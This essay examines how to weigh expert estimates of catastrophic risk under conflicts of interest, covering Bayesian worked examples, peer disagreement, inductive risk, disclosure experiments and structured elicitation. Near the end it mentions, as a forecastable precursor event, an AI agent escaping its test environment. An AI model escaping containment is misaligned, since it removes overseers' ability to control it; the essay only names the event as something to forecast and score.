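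An expert's motives can count against her bare word, but not against her reasons. To reject a claim only because of its source is to commit the genetic fallacy. In the 1950s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. He smoked, and he was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. His fees did not make the hypothesis less plausible, but a 1959 calculation by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one.

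Even when an expert's motives are a good reason to distrust her estimate, they justify only ignoring it, not believing the opposite. A reader who put the risk at 20 percent before hearing the estimate should still put it at 20 percent.

An expert's motives matter most when readers cannot check the expert's reasons. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, calls this dependence epistemic reliance, as when a patient has to trust a surgeon about whether to operate. Estimates of catastrophic risk usually combine claims readers can check with claims they must trust. Anyone who knows the 3/n rule can see that Fouchier was wrong to use 1/n, whoever funds him, but readers had only his word that extra containment and training cut the risk to a tenth. Readers also rely on an expert not to leave out important evidence, such as an accident record, because checking the argument won't reveal what was omitted.

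### What an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose an expert gains if people believe a chemical is safe. She says "safe" in 95 percent of the cases where it is safe and in 80 percent of those where it is dangerous. These figures are invented. A reader who starts with a 20 percent chance of danger and hears her say "safe" should calculate

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.174.

Her reassurance lowers the probability only to about 17 percent, because she would probably have given it anyway. If she says "dangerous", the calculation is

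0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.5.

An expert's warning raises the probability that the chemical is dangerous from 20 percent to 50 percent if she is four times as likely to give a warning when it is dangerous as when it is safe.

The pattern reverses when an expert benefits from raising alarm, as with the second expert in the table, who says "dangerous" in 95 percent of dangerous cases and 80 percent of safe ones. The third is equally likely to be either of the first two, and the reader can't tell which. The fourth has no stake in the answer and is right 90 percent of the time.

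| Expert | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from reassurance | 17% | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 6% | 23% |
| Has one of these interests, but unclear which | 16% | 25% |
| Has no stake | 3% | 69% |

An AI company's position is closest to the third row. If outsiders can't tell which answer benefits the company, they learn little from either answer.

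A warning that costs the speaker money is strong evidence only if such warnings are rare when there is no danger. If the first expert said "dangerous" in 15 percent of safe cases instead of 5 percent, perhaps because warnings attract attention, her warning would raise the probability of danger to just 25 percent. The same doubt applies to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Medical research gives some idea of how much interests distort experts' conclusions. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined reviews of medical research and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a significant result that favoured the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, where researchers have less freedom. In observational studies, which leave more to judgement, the odds of a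 significant result were 22.4 times as high with a sponsor as without. As with the forensic tools, more room for judgement went with a larger effect. Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on judgement, so an interested expert's estimate deserves a heavy discount.

Barrios and colleagues also asked economists and members of the American public how much they trusted various findings before and after learning of a conflict of interest. On average, trust fell by 28 percent. The researchers calculated that people treated a paper with a conflict as worth 39 percent less than the same paper without one. The amount of money made little difference: trust fell by 37 percent for a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 percent for $1 million. Reacting so similarly to small and large fees makes sense if bias comes mainly from motivated reasoning, which a small fee may be enough to start, but less sense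 if experts sell their conclusions. The survey measured readers' beliefs about bias, however, and those beliefs could be wrong.

Even a large correction for experts' motives cannot settle the biggest disputes. If the strongest effect in the forensic experiment applied to estimates of a catastrophe, it might separate the two sides by a factor of about seven. Correcting Fouchier's estimate by the full factor of seven would change it from one escape in 33 billion years to one in about 5 billion. His critics' estimate would still be millions of times higher, so readers have to examine the factors behind each estimate.

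### Beliefs that depend on training and company

Money is one of many things that can influence a belief without bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. This pattern disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. The same worry applies to a virologist who would have become an epidemiologist if another department had offered her a place.

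In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that such an influence should reduce our confidence only if it may have made us break our own standards of reasoning. He compares it to a lack of oxygen, which can impair a pilot's judgement without her noticing. If she realises that she is flying high enough to be at risk, she should become less confident in her fuel calculation, even if it is correct. Cohen should likewise become less confident if Oxford may have made him overlook faults in his professors' arguments that he would have noticed in anyone else's. But if the two universities taught different standards, and their students applied them perfectly, Elga thinks Cohen can remain confident. His standards might still be wrong, but everyone faces that possibility.

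By this test, an industry toxicologist should worry if she generally trusts animal studies but doubts those that find cancer, because she may be breaking her own rule. A physicist who trusts theory and an engineer who trusts accident reports can both stay confident if each is consistent.

Vavova's stricter rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. In her example, you take part in an experiment and see data that convinces you pet therapy helps patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data. You can't reply that pet therapy works and so you were in the other half, because that assumes what is in doubt.

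If you left convinced, you may be more likely than not to have seen the images. If half the people saw the images and were all convinced, and the data alone convinced half of the others, then two thirds of the convinced people had seen the images. If your belief deserves 90 percent confidence if you did not see them and 50 percent if you did, your confidence should be about 63 percent.

Cohen believed that Harvard trained philosophers as well as Oxford did. One of the two groups must be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group, so Vavova concludes that he should become less confident. She thinks people need to become less confident only when they have evidence of a probable error. If they had to prove their reliability before believing anything, they couldn't believe much.

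The asteroid dispute shows why Vavova's stricter rule suits risk experts better than Elga's test. Wood and his colleagues may have fully met their own standards when they treated asteroids like bombs, and if so, Elga's test would have given them no reason for doubt. Under Vavova's rule, they should have become less confident when they learned that capable scientists with different training expected small asteroids to break up harmlessly.

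### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. It seems clear that each should now think the other's answer is about as likely to be right as their own. In 2007 Adam Elga defended the equal weight view, which extends this to harder questions. Thomas Kelly objected that it ignores the evidence itself, because a person who has reasoned correctly has better grounds for her answer than a peer who has made a mistake. This is true, but a person who has made a mistake usually thinks she has reasoned correctly too.

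Equal weight is also hard to apply to very small probabilities. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the sceptics' final median for existential catastrophe was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. Averaging the odds geometrically, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, gives 1.7 percent. Both methods weight the two groups equally, but their results differ by a factor of six, so a reader who accepts equal weighting still has to choose between them.

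It may also be unclear whether two experts are peers. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about a moral issue such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side considers the other equally reliable. The same may be true of people who disagree about AI. A track record is better evidence of whether they are peers because it does not depend on either side's opinion of the other. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions, which is a good reason to treat them as peers on questions about the next few years, but a much weaker reason to do so on questions about 2100.

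When two experts are otherwise equal, a financial stake is in itself a reason to give one of them less weight. However, people seem to discount outsiders for this more readily than members of their own field. Barrios and colleagues found that when an expert witness had written a paper on competition law, economists who specialised in that area reduced their trust less than financial economists did. When a financial consultant had written about a trading strategy, the financial economists reduced their trust less. Each group may have known its own field's safeguards better, but its members may also have been reluctant to suspect close colleagues.

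### How the cost of error affects the evidence required

Some influence of values on science is legitimate. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

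Let p be the probability of danger, L the harm from ignoring a real danger and C the cost of a false alarm. Declaring a danger has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (C + L).

An expert who thinks a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real danger would call a chemical dangerous if the probability that it is harmful were above 50 percent. For an expert who thinks ignoring a real danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. If both put the probability at 5 percent, the first could honestly call the chemical safe and the second could honestly call it dangerous.

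Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for anyone estimating a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't remove every value judgement. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has decided that the evidence for that number is good enough.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such decisions also arise during the research. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. Over the years, several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who counts every doubtful case as a cancer will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. The tumour count that a risk analyst receives already reflects this choice.

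High stakes don't always justify declaring a danger on less evidence. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's view that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". Sagan and Rudner can both be right, despite seeming to disagree, if a false alarm would also do great harm, for example by leading governments to abandon a valuable technology. Experts who disagree about how harmful a false alarm would be will also disagree about how much proof to require.

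Inductive risk justifies only some uses of values. Douglas later argued that experts may use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence that a claim is true. They should also consider the consequences of error for everyone affected. A laboratory director who demands overwhelming proof of danger because a warning would close her laboratory gives too much weight to her own loss. Outsiders often can't tell which consequences she considered, but they can ask her to state her threshold before she sees the results and then check whether she keeps to it.

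### Does disclosure help?

Institutions most often deal with conflicts of interest by asking experts to disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. As Cain describes in his dissertation, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators earned money for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The six jars held $18.16 on average. The advisers could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

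| | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers exaggerated by $4 more. Estimates moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was too little to offset the added exaggeration. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off.

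The rise in the average estimate after disclosure and the increase in how far estimators departed from the advice could both easily be due to chance. The increase in error is better established. A hidden conflict did no measurable harm, but only because the students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice happened to help them. The researchers also compared the estimates with what impartial advisers privately thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the average error rose from $3.41 with aligned interests to $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

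Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest might make advisers more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Robertson repeated the estimators' half of the experiment online and found that their errors were 34 percent larger when the conflict was disclosed. He reused the advice from the original study, so his experiment confirms that people don't correct enough for exaggeration but doesn't test whether advisers exaggerate more after disclosure.

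The coin experiment is unrealistic in one respect, since a student who advises a stranger about coins has no professional reputation to protect. But *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the experiments in which disclosure works are often unrealistic too, because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying. Real bias is usually harder to see. *Nothing to declare* offers stronger support for disclosure, reporting that it leads advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. The coin experiment could not show this benefit, because the researchers assigned the conflicts and the advisers could not refuse them.

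Professional readers do not respond consistently to conflicts of interest either. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians a description of an invented antidepressant study. Those who read that its lead investigator had several conflicts of interest rated it 31 percent less credible. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, however, Dutch psychiatrists rated research summaries about equally credible whether or not they mentioned industry funding. They found favourable results less credible than unfavourable ones, perhaps because they already suspected that a company had funded the favourable studies. If so, they would have learned little from the disclosure.

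Experts can disclose their conflicts of interest when they estimate any risk, even one that has never materialised, but disclosure doesn't tell readers how much to adjust the estimate. Robertson found that disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Such advisers are hard to find on global risks, because few people know enough to estimate these risks and have no stake in the answer.

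### Better ways to ask

Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure. One option is to change how institutions collect estimates. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Delphi doesn't require data from past catastrophes, and anonymity makes experts less embarrassed about changing their minds around colleagues or an employer.

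Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to weight experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ranges should contain the true value. On a ten-question test, a well-calibrated expert would have four or fewer correct ranges only about once in 7,000 attempts, so someone with that result gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

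In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke used 33 earlier studies to test Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions. They calculated weights from 80 percent of the test questions in each study and used the rest to check them. In 26 of the studies, the weighted answers scored better than a simple average of the experts. The gain came from much narrower ranges, and calibration was somewhat worse. Cooke had a stake in the method, but the data are available for others to check.

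When a catastrophe is unprecedented, experts have to be tested on questions about other subjects. Asking an expert on laboratory accidents how many laboratory infections a country reported last year tests her knowledge of accidents but not her judgement about a global pandemic. She may also answer the test honestly and become biased only when her employer's interests are involved, so the organisers should include some questions whose answers her employer would dislike.

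Another approach is to ask different experts about each factor. Engineers could estimate how often a filter fails, doctors how well a drug works and epidemiologists how far an infection spreads. If none of them sees the others' figures, they can't easily adjust their own to produce a welcome final answer. In 2001 the psychologist Donald MacGregor reviewed experiments on breaking estimates into parts, and concluded that it helps most with quantities people know little about. Those experiments mostly concerned numbers that researchers could look up, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Somebody must also check for causes that make several safeguards fail together, such as the mistakes at the CDC, because specialists who each see one factor may all overlook them. The method can be used even for a catastrophe that has never happened, provided that some of its steps have. It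 also shows exactly where the experts disagree, as the comparison of Fouchier with his critics did.

Mixed panels are useful for unprecedented events too. Suppose that the first two experts in the earlier example, one who gains from reassurance and one who gains from alarm, serve on a panel and make their errors independently. If each gives the answer that benefits them, the reader's probability stays at 20 percent. If both say "safe", it falls to 5 percent, and if both say "dangerous", it rises to 54 percent. A mixed panel is most informative when its members agree, because one side is then speaking against its own interest. When they disagree, they can still point out what their opponents have left out, although in the adversarial collaboration on AI, eight weeks of this barely changed either group's forecasts. Organisers can also create a false balance if they give a handful of dissenters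 half the seats.

Experts can also publish forecasts in advance for others to score. This discourages convenient answers that could prove wrong, but it works poorly for the catastrophe itself, because a decade without one does little to show whether a low estimate or a far lower one is more accurate. The scored forecasts instead need to cover more frequent events that come earlier in the path to a catastrophe, such as the number of laboratory infections next year or whether an AI agent escapes its test environment. An expert who forecasts these well deserves more trust about those steps, but she might still be wrong about what would follow, such as whether governments could contain an outbreak.
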